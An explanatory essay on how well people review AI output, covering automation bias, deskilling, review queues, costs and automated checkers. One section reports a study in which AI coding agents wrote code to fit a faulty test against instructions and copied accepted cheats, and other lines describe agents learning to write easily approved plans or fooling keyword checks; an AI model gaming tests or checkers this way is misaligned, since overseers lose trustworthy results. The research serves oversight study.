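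AI support has done better where a person can check a narrow suggestion directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which software flagged possible growths during the examination. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor can check a flagged spot by looking at it again, but may have to reconsider the whole case to check a diagnosis of a rare disease. Similarly, three suspicious clauses highlighted by a contract tool may well be easier to review than a finished redline.

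People and AI can also work on the same case separately. A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that combining diagnoses from people and AI models gave the most accurate results, because people and AI make different mistakes (reported by analytica-world). *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* summarises a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses in complex cases. In both studies, the doctors contributed their own knowledge rather than just approving the AI's answer.

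A firm could instead divide the job in advance and give each part to the human or the AI, whichever does it better. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this, but only three of their 106 experiments tried it. The average result was positive (*g* = 0.22) but could easily be due to chance.

Kaya and Bogers compared recruiters, AI and the two together in everyday work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They studied 58,765 searches for job candidates between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an AI recommended 100 people from the CV database. Recruiters could look through the list before searching for themselves, or skip it.

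The study measured gender balance, not the quality of the candidates. It divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so 1 means equal chances. The ratio was 0.699 for the AI's top recommendations, 0.813 for candidates whom recruiters contacted without using the list, and 0.854 for those they contacted after using it. On this measure, recruiters using the list came closer to equal chances than either the recruiters or the AI alone.

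However, recruiters decided for each job whether to use the list, based partly on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the two sets of jobs may have differed from the start. The ratio also compares women and men across the whole database, whatever their qualifications for the job. A fair search for a carpenter might score well below 1 if few women in the database were carpenters.

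The overall ratio of 0.854 covers two groups of candidates. Among those whom recruiters picked from the AI's list, the ratio was 0.791, better than the AI managed alone but slightly below what recruiters achieved when they ignored the list. Among those whom recruiters then found themselves, it was 0.876. Checking the AI's list removed some of its bias, but the combination did best because recruiters also searched for candidates themselves. An employer that kept the check but dropped the search to save time would probably lose the advantage.

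## Can reviewers find the errors, and do they keep the skill to find them?

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on the AI she is checking as well as on her own skill, and it can fall as the AI improves. If one contract in five contains an error, a lawyer finds something most mornings and has a reason to keep looking. If only one in 500 does, she may go weeks without finding anything, and close reading starts to feel pointless. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The study didn't test contract review, but a lawyer who has stopped expecting errors probably misses more of them too.

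The remaining errors may also be harder to see. A weak model might leave a clause half-finished or contradict itself, which gives the lawyer a reason to slow down, but a strong model writes the wrong clause as smoothly as the right one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that the AI was right.

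Reviewers often see only the AI's conclusion. A partner can ask a junior lawyer why she accepted a liability clause and notice if she hesitates. But when an AI's redline leaves the clause unchanged, the partner can't tell whether the AI considered it or missed it. To check, the partner has to read the customer's changes, compare them with the playbook and decide how to respond, which is most of the original job.

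### When skipping the check makes sense

A better AI can produce worse results even when the reviewer isn't lazy. Dell’Acqua shows this with a simple model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer. Checking a case takes effort, which subtracts *C* from her payoff, but she then always gets it right. If she follows the AI without checking, her expected payoff is the probability that the AI is right. She therefore checks only when the probability that the AI is wrong is greater than *C*.

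Suppose *C* is 0.1. A mediocre AI leaves the reviewer 85% sure of each answer, so she checks every case and makes no mistakes. A better AI leaves her 95% sure, so checking is no longer worth the effort, and 5 in every 100 decisions are wrong. In the full model, the AI's certainty varies from case to case, and the accuracy of the pair follows a U-shaped curve. Accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless, because the reviewer checks everything, and when the AI is perfect, but it is lower in between.

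Much of this depends on the assumption that checking always works. It also makes algorithm aversion look helpful, because a reviewer who distrusts the AI checks more often, and under it checking can never do harm. But in the trials above, doctors often rejected good advice in favour of their own wrong answers. Dell'Acqua accepts that if checking were imperfect, the curve would look more like a J.

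### The recruiters who fell asleep at the wheel

Dell'Acqua then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whether each applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew every applicant's real score. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

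He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a benchmark that was always right. He told them roughly how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 applications, with feedback on each, and the results come from the other 32.

| AI the recruiter had | AI alone | Recruiter's accuracy | Seconds per application |
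|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Weaker | about 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Better | about 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters using the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those using the better one, which suggests that people check an AI's work less carefully when they trust it.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. On right-or-wrong decisions, the one-point gap between the weaker and better AI could easily be due to chance. The main finding rests on a ten-point score that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence. Recruiters with the weaker AI averaged about 7.4 on that score and those with the better AI about 7.2, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

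The pattern came mainly from experienced recruiters, who were right about 76% of the time with the weaker AI, 74% with the better one and 73% with none. Big Think reported that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI, but Dell'Acqua's figures don't support this.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers. The better AI would have scored 85% alone, but the recruiters brought the score down to 74%, so he would remove them from simple predictions like this one. They paid too little attention to find the AI's errors, yet they also overruled a good deal of correct advice. The results for the perfect AI support his view, because recruiters overruled it in about 15% of cases, wrongly each time, even though they had been told it was right more than 99% of the time.

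Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, because the recruiters read almost identical descriptions of the two systems, one of which had performed "very well" and the other "well". He has more confidence in the findings on time and effort. His assessment seems right, so the study is a poor reason to buy a worse AI. Firms would do better to find other ways to keep reviewers reading.

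### How often professionals catch a wrong answer

Experiments that give people wrong advice measure more directly whether reviewers catch errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and even the most experienced only 46%.

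Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to receive either sound advice on six written cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9%, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Since the advice was wrong on only half the cases, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which evidently didn't protect them.

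*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a similar problem in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. AI improved their work on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as difficult. One task combined a tricky statistical issue with misleading data. According to Big Think, consultants got it right 84% of the time without AI and only 60–70% of the time with it. Many of those who got it wrong with AI would probably have solved it without AI.

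The AI in that experiment is several generations old, and the researchers chose the task because the AI would fail at it. These studies show what professionals do when an AI makes such errors, but not how often a current system makes them. They may overstate how well professionals catch errors, because errors were much more common in the experiments than they would be in a good AI's output. On the other hand, a doctor may read more carefully when the patient is real.

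### People who oversee tend to redo the work

Many reviewers start by redoing an AI's work when they are told to oversee it but not how. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. One said she knew she was supposed to oversee the system, but the layout of the answers made her fall back into old habits.

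The reviewers' instinct to mark the answers independently was sound, because an independent mark is the best check on the AI's. But they soon realised that they couldn't finish, and many found the work frustrating. They suggested instead looking at answers with no marks or full marks, unusual answers, or students the AI had narrowly failed. Some also considered checking whatever was easiest or most fun.

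Reviewers' feelings affected which errors they wanted to find. One participant, who checked answers with full marks, felt bad about taking marks away from students. Another looked for students the AI had wrongly failed and found this much more satisfying. If every reviewer acted on these feelings, the system would correct harsh marks and leave generous ones alone. A lawyer who enjoys arguing about liability but finds payment terms boring could leave most of the errors in those terms.

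The participants then redesigned the screens on paper. Two groups left out the "accept" and "reject" buttons for individual answers, to discourage reviewers from regrading everything, and one group separated finding errors from fixing them. Nobody tested whether these designs would help reviewers catch more errors.

In a later study, Faas and colleagues put new designs into use by changing the screen for the eight statistics tutors in week 9 of their three-month project. Tutors could now choose conversations by length, save them for later, share odd ones with each other, write to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, so that the tutors could see their feedback have some effect.

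The tutors valued the filter and the sharing page, but they still found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments mattered. One realised he had seen a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another, and several wanted an agreed idea of how the assistant should behave, which no interface could provide. Reviewers can't know whether they have caught an error until the people in charge decide what counts as one.

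Both projects were small and studied how overseers felt, not how many errors they found. The findings are still useful for a firm planning full review, because boredom and an unclear goal could plausibly lower the catch rate, and neither would show up in a short experiment.

### Watching an agent

AI agents make several of these problems worse, according to Mitchell and colleagues. A chatbot gives its user one answer to check, whereas an agent may plan a job, search files, run tools, change its plan and summarise what it did, faster than anyone can follow. A user who relies on the summary may miss a failure that the agent left out. The agent may also ask for permission so often that the user approves without much thought, which the paper calls "approval fatigue".

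The paper's main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who watches an agent do the work gets less practice doing it and becomes a worse judge of the result. Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. As a system becomes more capable, its operator becomes less prepared for the rare occasions when she has to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues add that tired reviewers could make the AI worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' reactions. If a user approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts the approval as a success, later versions may learn to write plans that are easy to approve.

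Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents is harder than learning to judge search results, because an agent acts instead of returning something for the user to evaluate, and because agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their account of how reviewers lose their judgement is convincing, but it comes from a position paper with no new experiments, so it doesn't show how quickly reviewers lose that judgement or how much they lose.

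### Invented citations

Court records show that checking sometimes fails outside experiments. Language models sometimes invent legal cases, and lawyers and litigants sometimes cite them. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It held about 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

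An invented case is about the easiest serious error to catch, because a lawyer only has to look it up. If a fake reaches the judge, it's usually because nobody did. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, opposing counsel told the lawyers that they couldn't find the cases. The lawyers stood by their citations and gave the court what they said were copies of the opinions. The copies also came from ChatGPT, which had invented the cases, so getting them wasn't much of a check.

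However, the database can't show how often checking fails, because many of the people in it had no professional to check their work. The legal data company Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers has still grown quickly, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

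The database also includes only fakes that somebody noticed and a court wrote about, so we can't tell from it what share of fakes get caught. A hundred entries could mean that lawyers filed 100 fakes and the courts noticed them all, or that lawyers filed 5,000 and the courts noticed 2%.

Nobody knows how many filings to divide the total by, either. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compared an earlier total with roughly 40 million American cases since January 2023 and got one documented hallucination for every 41,000 cases. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and Clio, which sells software to lawyers, acknowledges that some fakes slip through. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in legal research tools, but those are errors in the tools' answers before a lawyer has checked them. To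 measure how many of these errors lawyers catch, a researcher would have to follow the same answers from the tool to the court.

The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, although Charlotin may still find more decisions from recent months. He doesn't think there are that many cases, and he largely credits better AI for the fall, which probably does explain much of it.

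Other errors may be taking the place of invented cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes an AI citing a real case for something that isn't in it. A citation search will find the case, and a skim may confirm that it concerns the right area of law, so the lawyer has to read and understand it to catch the error. A falling count of invented cases is therefore good news about the errors that are easiest to catch, but little evidence that these harder ones are also falling.

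### Losing the skill, or never learning it

To recognise a bad clause, a lawyer has to know what a good one looks like, and she learned that by writing them. The best-known evidence that experts can lose such a skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths. It covered only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

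The drop of six percentage points is large, though the plausible range runs from 1.6 to 10.5. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so something else that changed in those months, such as the patients or the workload, may explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's prompt. If so, a few weeks without it might restore their old detection rate.

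Patients whose doctors use AI may still be better off overall, since AI greatly raised detection in the randomised colonoscopy trial described earlier. Deskilling matters when the software is unavailable or when it misses a growth, which is the kind of error human review is meant to catch.

Firms can lose some skills without much harm. Few clients would mind if their lawyer could no longer search printed volumes of old cases. The skills worth protecting are the ones people need for judging whether the AI is wrong.

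People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skills to find its errors. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to write code with a programming library they hadn't used before, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, developers with AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without it, and the AI group wasn't significantly faster. The widest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer of AI code needs most. But developers who asked the AI for explanations did much better than those who just had it write the code. The experiment covered a single short task, so it can't show whether the gap would close with months of practice.

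*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI on the job in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Some law schools, including Berkeley's, now bar AI for most coursework.

Senior partners also use AI for work that once went to juniors, according to the ACCA interviews. A firm saves money immediately but may not notice the loss of skill for ten years, when the partners who learned by drafting retire and their successors have mostly read drafts. By then the skill would be hard to rebuild, because the firm would have few people left who could teach it. An AI good enough to need no reviewers would solve the problem, but no firm can count on having one by a particular date.

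Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. A law firm might have each lawyer draft one contract in 20 from scratch, and have juniors write their own redline before they see the AI's. The Polish study gives some reason to expect this to help, but neither it nor Mitchell and colleagues' paper shows how much practice would be enough.

### What raises the catch rate

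Mitchell and colleagues use the term "canaries" for errors that a firm plants in AI drafts. They suggest that a reviewer who misses them should take a break, change tasks or get more training.

Planting errors is one of the best ways to measure the catch rate, provided that they resemble real ones. Misspelt names would test very little, and some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as failing to challenge an unlimited liability clause. The firm also needs to plant many errors to get a precise estimate. If a lawyer catches 16 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 58% and 92%, but if she catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74–85%. Someone also has to check that every planted error is removed before the contract reaches the client.

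Seeding may also raise the catch rate by making errors more common. If the AI gets one contract in 100 wrong and the firm adds errors to nine of the others, one in ten of the contracts the lawyer reviews will contain an error. The picture-search experiment suggests this would help, but the evidence is indirect, and a reviewer might learn to spot the seeded errors and relax once she has found one.

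A reviewer can write down her own judgement before she sees the AI's. The dermatology trial described earlier offers some support for this. In all 31 cases where the AI was wrong but the doctor ended up right, the doctor had chosen the right answer before seeing the AI's.

The benefit for overall accuracy is less clear. A reviewer may cling to a wrong first answer, and the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial did no better when they answered first. A first judgement also takes time. For contracts, a shorter version may be enough, in which the lawyer reads the customer's changes and lists the clauses that worry her before opening the redline.

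Source links make checking quicker, and they help most when the check is simple. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's guide, offers free tools for comparing AI's legal work with court records. Software can also confirm that every cited case exists, leaving the lawyer to read what the cases say.

The evidence that links to sources help in harder cases is mixed at best, since the dermatology trial suggested that a source can also make a wrong answer more convincing. A firm could show the exact playbook sentence beside the clause on screen, so the lawyer can see whether they match without clicking.

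**Feedback.** Reviewers seldom learn which errors they missed, so they have little chance to change how they read. The case for telling them rests mostly on common sense. Every recruiter in Dell'Acqua's experiment received feedback during practice, so the experiment can't show whether feedback helped. He writes that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it better, but their advantage over recruiters without AI stayed at about three percentage points during the main task, when they got no feedback.

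The statistics tutors felt more capable after the researchers changed their screen, and one valued the comments on his feedback but wanted them sooner and more often. Because the researchers made all the changes at once, no one can tell which of them made the difference, and feeling more capable doesn't show that the tutors caught more errors. A firm that already plants errors could test feedback properly at little extra cost by showing half of its reviewers the errors they missed, then comparing how many each group catches a month later.

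## When human review limits speed and volume

Most ways of helping a reviewer catch a larger share of errors take more of her time, and a firm with a fast AI will probably run short of reviewer time before anything else.

Suppose a contract takes 120 minutes to draft and 30 minutes to review. If AI cuts the drafting to 2 minutes, the job takes 32 minutes instead of 150, which is 4.7 times as fast. Even if AI drafted instantly, the review would still take 30 minutes, so faster drafting can't make the job more than five times as fast. Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

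Human review also limits volume. One reviewer can read 16 such contracts in an eight-hour day, whether the AI can draft 20 or 20,000. To handle more, the firm has to hire reviewers, shorten each review or let some contracts go out unread.

Review may also take longer than 30 minutes if the lawyer can't see how the AI arrived at its draft. At 45 minutes per review, the job would be only about three times as fast as it was without AI.

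### Why a busy reviewer causes long delays

Outputs also have to wait to be reviewed. In the simplest standard queueing model, outputs arrive at random and one reviewer handles them one at a time, taking longer over some than others. If she can review *m* outputs an hour and *n* arrive, the average time from an output's arrival to her decision is 1/(*m* − *n*) hours. The table shows the results for a reviewer who can handle ten an hour.

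| Outputs arriving per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 12 | All of it | Grows without end |

Increasing a reviewer's load from 8 outputs an hour to 9.5 adds only 19% to her work but quadruples the turnaround time. Each review takes her six minutes on average, yet at 9.5 an hour the average output waits almost two hours before she starts on it. When several outputs arrive together, or one takes her half an hour, she needs spare time later to catch up, and at that rate she has hardly any. A manager who sees that she is free for a fifth of the day and fills that time with more reviews may therefore slow the service badly.

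If 12 outputs arrive each hour and a reviewer can check about 10, the backlog grows by about two an hour. After a 40-hour week, some 80 outputs are waiting, which is a full day's work for the reviewer.

A small increase in her speed helps just as dramatically. If 9.5 outputs arrive an hour and she can handle 12 instead of 10, the average time falls from two hours to 24 minutes. Hurrying her is therefore tempting, because the firm sees the shorter queue immediately but may not see any fall in her catch rate. A second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the average to about eight minutes without hurrying anyone, but each reviewer would then be busy less than half the time.

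Hiring reviewers helps less if the work keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) starts from the condition that the review load, meaning the number of outputs multiplied by the review time each one needs, must stay within the time reviewers have. If that load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once postpones overload by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load would postpone it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more, since halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

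Naito is referring to places where anyone may submit work, such as courts and patent offices. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the jump to AI drafting. Naito also cites evidence that patent examiners search less and grant more patents when a promotion leaves them with fewer hours per application, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

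Law firms and clinics are in a better position because they can turn clients away, and each contract or appointment brings in money that can pay for its review. Overload is avoidable under Naito's own mathematics if capacity grows as fast as the load. These firms can therefore often afford enough reviewers, but they still have to decide whether each review is worth its cost.

### When a review pays for itself

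Review pays when the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time, the delay and the harm from her false corrections. Let *H* be the average harm from an error, *T* the cost of her time and *D* the cost of the delay. With *a*, *c*, *r* and *f* as before, review pays if

(1 − *a*)*crH* > *T* + *D* + *afH*

Suppose an AI gets 2% of contracts wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those (*cr* = 0.5) but introduces errors into 0.2% of the correct ones (*f* = 0.002). Each review costs $40 in reviewer time and $5 in delay.

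| Average per contract | If an error costs $2,000 | If an error costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm she prevents | $20.00 | $100.00 |
| Harm from her false corrections | $3.92 | $19.60 |
| Her time | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| Delay | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Net result | $28.92 loss | $35.40 gain |

Human review breaks even when each error causes about $5,600 of harm. A more accurate AI would raise that threshold. If the error rate fell to 1%, review would cost about $15 more per contract than it saved, even if each error caused $10,000 of harm.

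Hurrying the reviewer doesn't necessarily save money. If she spent half as long on each contract, the firm would save $20. But if she then fixed only a quarter of the errors instead of half, the gain in the $10,000 case would fall from $35.40 to $5.40.

The harm from delay varies widely. Five dollars may be about right as the cost of delaying a confidentiality agreement that nobody needs until Friday, but a patient with a serious infection could suffer far more harm from two hours in a review queue.

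The rule also leaves out some benefits of review. A small company that one bad clause could bankrupt may sensibly pay more for review than the average loss it prevents, as people do when they buy insurance. Reviewers' corrections can also improve later drafts, even when a particular review isn't worthwhile on its own. Because the rule uses averages, a firm should apply it separately to each type of work.

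### More code than people can read

Software companies have the best records of what happens when AI produces more work than people can review. Their developers submit code in pull requests, sets of changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the main program, and the system logs each step.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The engineers met this goal about ten months later. By then, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

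The reviewers coped by reviewing less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

These findings give some support for dropping routine approval, because quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers didn't seem to need more bug fixes after submitting AI-written code. But developers reverse a change only if someone notices that it's bad, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

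Results from a much larger group of companies are less encouraging about output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times or not at all. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but had no clear effect on the number of tasks or projects that firms finished. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished work.

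Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), quoting an Ars Technica report, gives more of the study's figures. After firms adopted agents, the time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%. Reviewers wrote 35% more comments per pull request and asked for changes almost twice as often. If those requests were justified, the AI's code needed more correction, and reviews were slower partly because reviewers were catching real faults.

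Reviews also slowed down at the company that He and colleagues studied, even though AI did much of the reviewing there. After the company set its goal, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other, similar-sized ones by the same developer. Across the 718 firms, people still did most of the reviewing. About 80% of the firms used some AI code review by March 2026, but AI agents wrote only 23.3% of the review comments.

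The company in He and colleagues' study was unusually well suited to AI coding tools because it didn't limit their use and had plenty of new code. This may help explain why its output rose so much. The two studies also measured success differently, and doubling the number of pull requests doesn't mean doubling the amount of useful software.

Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, reports more encouraging results in *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* Pull requests rose and completion times fell at more than 700 companies between November 2025 and January 2026. This 13-week trend can't show what AI caused, but it may mean that firms are learning to clear the backlog, either by reviewing better or by reviewing less.

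### Delays that approval doesn't cause

Human review is only one of the things that slow work down after the AI has finished. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. When developers adopted AI agents that work alongside them, they produced 741% more lines of code and 65% more pull requests, but released only 20% more software.

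Most of that drop comes before the developer asks anyone else to approve the code. Between writing code and submitting a pull request, a developer has to decide what to build, try it out and throw away what doesn't work. AI may also write longer code for the same job. Approval can account for only some of the later drop, from 65% to 20%, because someone also has to decide that the product is ready to release.

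Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI output can replace human effort at the next stage, is 0.25. Zero would mean that the two only work in fixed proportions, and 0.25 is low enough that even unlimited code would lead to only a limited increase in finished software. In the four app marketplaces they studied, the number of new apps has risen but people's total use of new apps has not, and no change to code review would fix that.

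An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly lists other steps that delay software, including product decisions, quality testing and compliance. But it also describes a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, an engineering director at Anthropic, who said that verification, code review and security now slow her team down, while writing code rarely does. So approval does limit some teams, though it isn't the only limit.

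Fixing security flaws also takes more than approval. When an AI reports a flaw in a program, the program's maintainers have to confirm that the flaw is real, then write, test and release a fix. Only the first step is a review of the AI's finding, so the flaw would still need to be fixed if they skipped it.

A firm can measure how much delay approval causes by logging when the AI finishes a draft, when the reviewer opens it, when the reviewer makes a decision and when the client has a usable result. Suppose a contract waits six hours for a lawyer, takes her 20 minutes to review and then spends nine days with the customer's legal team. Removing her review would save less than 3% of the total time. But for a routine repeat prescription, approval might cause nearly all of the delay.

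### The argument from policing

Some critics think the conflict between speed and oversight has causes beyond a shortage of reviewers. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that police forces can't have both the full gains from automating analysis and real human oversight of it.

Relins and Birks contrast language models with older, narrower tools. When a tool produces a face match or a risk score, an officer can weigh it against what else she knows about the case. But a language model that summarises a case file produces the analysis she would otherwise have written. To find a mistake in it, she must already know the right analysis or work it out from the file. If she has to work it out, she can't really oversee the AI without losing most of the effort it saved her. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI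 until there is enough evidence about how it performs on specific police tasks.

They are right that nobody can have the full gains, for the same reason that 30 minutes of review limits the contract job to five times its old speed. But partial gains can be large. Even when the lawyer spends that half hour reading properly, the firm saves almost two hours per contract.

A lot of work is also much quicker to check than to do. Suppose a detective asks an AI to look for contradictions in 2,000 pages of witness statements, and it reports that one witness puts the same car in two different streets on pages 212 and 1,640. She can confirm this in a couple of minutes, though finding it herself might have taken a week.

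The detective would have to read the file herself to know whether the AI found every contradiction, including one that would clear her suspect. So the argument is strong when the danger is that AI leaves something out, but weak when AI makes a claim and points to the evidence for it. She can safely use AI to find extra leads, but it would be reckless to assume there are none because the AI didn't find any.

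Quick checks can also test the wrong thing. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which AI-written code that passed its automated tests was often unfit for use. They also point out that an incident summary may look like harmless paperwork, but a supervisor may rely on it to decide whether someone needs protection. An officer who checked only the names and dates would leave the information needed for that decision unchecked.

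Relins and Birks go too far in saying that any tool built on a general-purpose model should count as general-purpose, however narrow its task. If a police force uses a model only to copy dates and number plates from forms, it can compare a few thousand of the model's answers with the correct ones to estimate its error rate, much as it would for older software. It would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, but that is far less work than checking every form.

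### Letting software do the checking

If reviewers are scarce, a firm can have software do some of the checking. The simplest kind applies fixed rules. For example, a program can confirm almost instantly that a contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, and it checks the ten-thousandth contract as carefully as the first. But if a customer has slipped unlimited liability into the definition of "losses", the program will miss it unless someone has written a rule for that.

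Tests, which run a piece of work on cases with known answers, are more flexible and are standard in software. But they are only as good as the people who write them, and an AI may learn to pass the tests without doing the job.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied AI agents working on programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test, but the only way to pass was to write code to fit the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated this way. When they could see a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% did, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work.

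A firm that looked only at the test results would have accepted the cheats and rejected the correct code. Similarly, if a program checks that each contract contains the words "liability is capped", an agent could put those words in a heading above a clause that makes liability unlimited.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code itself. It approved only one of 172 cheats. But of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, almost always with a label saying the reviewer had rejected it, 59 also cheated. Such a reviewer would protect clients from nearly all the bad code, though the firm would still have to redo about a third of those agents' work, which would reduce the time that AI saves.

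Warnings greatly reduced cheating. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them about the faulty test. Only 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two warnings. Bringing in a new agent may also help. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem, but this effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

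The choice of model mattered too. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a firm should test models on its own work before trusting such a ranking. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

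A second model can read a contract for its meaning, which fixed rules can't do, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the draft. For example, two AI checkers might each find half of the 20 errors in a set of 1,000 contracts. About 5 errors will get past both if the checkers miss errors independently, but 10 will if they miss the same ones, in which case the second checker adds nothing. Models also tend to repeat their own mistakes, and Epoch found that they rate their own output above better human work, so using a checker from a different developer seems sensible. Even then, the firm should measure how often both models miss the same error.

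Naito objects that an AI checker can be wrong, so someone has to check it, and that a person who approves work because the checker passed it is vouching for something nobody has reviewed. This is a fair criticism of the person's approval, but a firm doesn't have to check the AI checker on every contract. It can test the checker on a few hundred contracts with known errors, then test it again when the checker or the model whose work it reviews changes.

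The risk also depends on what the checker is allowed to do. A checker that can only send contracts to a lawyer takes a few minutes of her time with each false alarm, but when a checker can release contracts, any error it misses goes straight to the client.

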